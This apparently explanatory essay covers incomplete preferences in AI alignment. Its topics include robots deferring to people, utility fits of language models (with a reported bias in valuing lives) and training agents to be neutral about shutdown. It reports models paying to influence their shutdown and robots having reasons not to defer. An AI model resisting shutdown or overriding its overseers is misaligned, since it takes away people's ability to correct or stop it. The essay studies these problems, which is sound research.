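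The researchers try to solve this by letting people report that two options are incomparable, so that the robot can learn both functions. They prove that if the person is rational, no other action is then better than deferring to them. This is a weaker guarantee than before, because another action may be neither better nor worse than deferring. The robot also still has a reason not to defer when it is certain what a person wants and that person is prone to error.

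Part of the danger comes from overconfidence rather than from ignoring gaps. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot learned a single utility function from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it used only its best estimate of the function, but sometimes did when it tracked its uncertainty. Developers could therefore get some deference without representing gaps. But a robot with one function assumes the torn person has a true weight to discover, so as it sees more choices, it will become more confident that the weight is 0.5 and less likely to ask.

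### Choosing from undominated options

Researchers worried about giving AI a single objective before these results appeared. In 2019 Peter Eckersley used impossibility theorems from population ethics to argue that powerful AI systems should not maximise a single utility function that they treat as certain. In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising a function that omits some of a person's values can leave the person worse and worse off, if all the values compete for the same resources. Their result concerns omitted values, but a function learned from forced choices may include every value and still contain exchange rates between them that the person never had.

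Engineers can avoid a single total by keeping the objectives separate. The system then lists every undominated option, meaning one for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that such a list cannot identify hard choices. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list, although nobody would find it hard to choose between them. Similarly, A and (7, 6) are both undominated, although (7, 6) is better at every admissible weight.

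The system also has to select one option from the list. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that there are only three ways to do this. The system can use implicit weights, which bring back the common measure that incommensurable values lack. It can choose arbitrarily, in which case Spizzirri thinks it can no longer be said to follow human values. Or it can ask people each time, which becomes impractical when there are many decisions. For example, a system that moderates online content has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that no correct weights for such values exist.

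A system needs something beyond the list to select an option, but that doesn't have to be a set of weights. If the options are A+, B and the chamber music at the friend's house, D = (5, 5), all three are undominated, and no weight selects D. So a system that chose D would not be using a hidden exchange rate between friendship and music. An arbitrary choice is not necessarily misaligned. If the person's values permit both A and B, a system that picks either one has respected them.

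Spizzirri's objection to arbitrary choice is more convincing when the stakes are high, as they were for Sartre's student. The student could deliberate until he formed a preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that current AI systems cannot do the same, because people still set the rules by which these systems revise their objectives. It also questions whether people should want machines to have this ability, since a system that can change its objectives might adopt ones that people reject.

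### Language models that fit one function

Despite these arguments, a single utility function describes the choices of some language models well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot." They asked each model which of two described states it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then repeated the question with the descriptions in the opposite order and combined the answers.

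They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. An AI system should choose the outcome with the higher average more reliably when the averages are further apart and the utilities vary less. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger AI models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the gambles' outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

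These results are strong evidence that the models' answers aren't haphazard. They are much weaker evidence that the models have no gaps in their preferences, because the question gives a model no way to report one. Mazeika and colleagues took decisive choices between outcomes, and consistent choices when the wording changed, as signs of completeness. But a model with no exchange rate between two values could still choose decisively when forced to.

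The torn person would also do well on the test of predictive accuracy, which used only the outcome the model chose more often. A utility function with a weight of 0.5 would predict every one of these majority choices, because the torn person more often chooses whichever evening scores higher at that weight. The test for cycles is more informative, because if the torn person's weight changes from question to question, their answers about A, A+ and B will form a cycle about 16% of the time. The low rate of cycles in the largest models therefore suggests either that these models have few such gaps or that the 500 outcomes include few comparisons this close.

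Language models can also produce an even split for reasons that don't apply to people. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the order. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a paper from April 2026, finds that language models fail to sample properly even from simple probability distributions. A model with no preference might therefore give the same answer every time and appear to have one.

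Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates need similar care. They fitted a logarithmic curve to each model's utilities for different numbers of lives, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. The bias is worrying whatever its source, because a system that acts on it could harm people. But the curve gives an exact rate even if the model has only a vague tendency to favour one group.

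The preprint *Incoherent Values?* reports more mixed evidence about language models' coherence. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects more generally that economic studies of language models assume a model either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, so they cannot detect that a model finds options incommensurable.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a design that could reveal exchange rates more directly. A model chooses a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown or human oversight. The researchers vary the length of this period from 0 to 10. A model with a stable exchange rate should stop choosing 3 at about the same length each time. But the instructions tell the model to maximise its points, so a model that always chooses 3 may only be following them.

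### Alternatives to a single function

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* proposes a system with several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all favour the same option, the system prefers it. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the reward models would form the faithful set of utility functions described earlier. The paper presents this idea as conceptual and does not test it.

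Benavoli and colleagues took a step towards learning such a set by simulating a person with two utility functions, who could select both options when neither was better on both functions. From 100 of these choices, a statistical model recovered the two functions, apart from changes of scale that don't affect how each function ranks the options. Suitable data can therefore reveal gaps, but the simulated person followed the assumed rule exactly, and real people may not.

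A system that has identified a hard choice could ask a person to make it. This is reasonable when the decision is rare and there is time to think, such as when choosing a policy for allocating donor organs. But a self-driving car cannot ask its passenger about every trade-off between comfort and risk.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow norms appropriate to their role instead of people's preferences. For example, an assistant that books evenings might have a norm of keeping its user's promises, which would settle the choice if the user had promised Friday to the friend. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that such norms can themselves create incommensurable options. If the user had promised nothing, the norm would not help the assistant choose between A and B. Following role norms instead of preferences remains a philosophical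 proposal.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend trumping for decisions about whether to obey an instruction to shut down. They rank obedience above any amount of progress on a robot's tasks, because the tasks it could finish by staying on might be worth more in total than a fixed bonus for obeying. Such a ranking is easier to defend for a clear instruction than for values in general. If "do not kill" had the same priority, a robot might refuse to drive anywhere, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident.

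### Training an agent to have a gap

Thornley, who argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses, has helped to build agents that are meant to have such a gap. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues aim for agents that prefer one course of action to another only when both last the same amount of time. Such an agent would work well while it runs but would not sacrifice anything to run longer. Thornley and colleagues called this the Incomplete Preferences Proposal in a 2024 working paper.

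The researchers trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button postpones shutdown. The reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length of run, so the agent earns most by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can each time. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices between lengths. With two possible lengths, the entropy is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins the agent collected with the most it could have expected to collect in a run of that length. The agents learned to be neutral and useful.

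Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger reinforcement learning agents and to language models. On the researchers' measure, the reinforcement learning agents were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also gave the language models a new kind of task, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the training had these effects:

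| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to the new task, but an average probability of 0.30 is too high for anyone relying on the model never to interfere.

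An agent might choose at random because it has a gap or because it is indifferent. The difference should appear when one option improves. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a fully neutral agent keeps choosing at random even if a longer run would let it collect far more coins. An indifferent agent would switch to the longer run as soon as it offered one extra coin, so we should expect continued random choice from an agent with a gap.

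The same paper presents this behaviour as a serious drawback. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent gets 50.5 on average. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects every coin available in whichever run it chooses. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

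Whether the agent's lack of interest in the extra coins is an acceptable drawback depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown and how much harm they would do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the usual arguments for a catastrophic risk need substantial further assumptions. But if the risk is serious, this lack of interest is an advantage, because an agent that will run longer for enough coins has a reason to resist shutdown when that many are at stake.

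In these experiments, the designers decided where the gap should be rather than trying to copy one from a person's values. To train an assistant that leaves A and B unranked but still prefers (7, 6) to both, developers would need to know which trades between friendship and music its user has settled. Forced choices alone do not provide that information.
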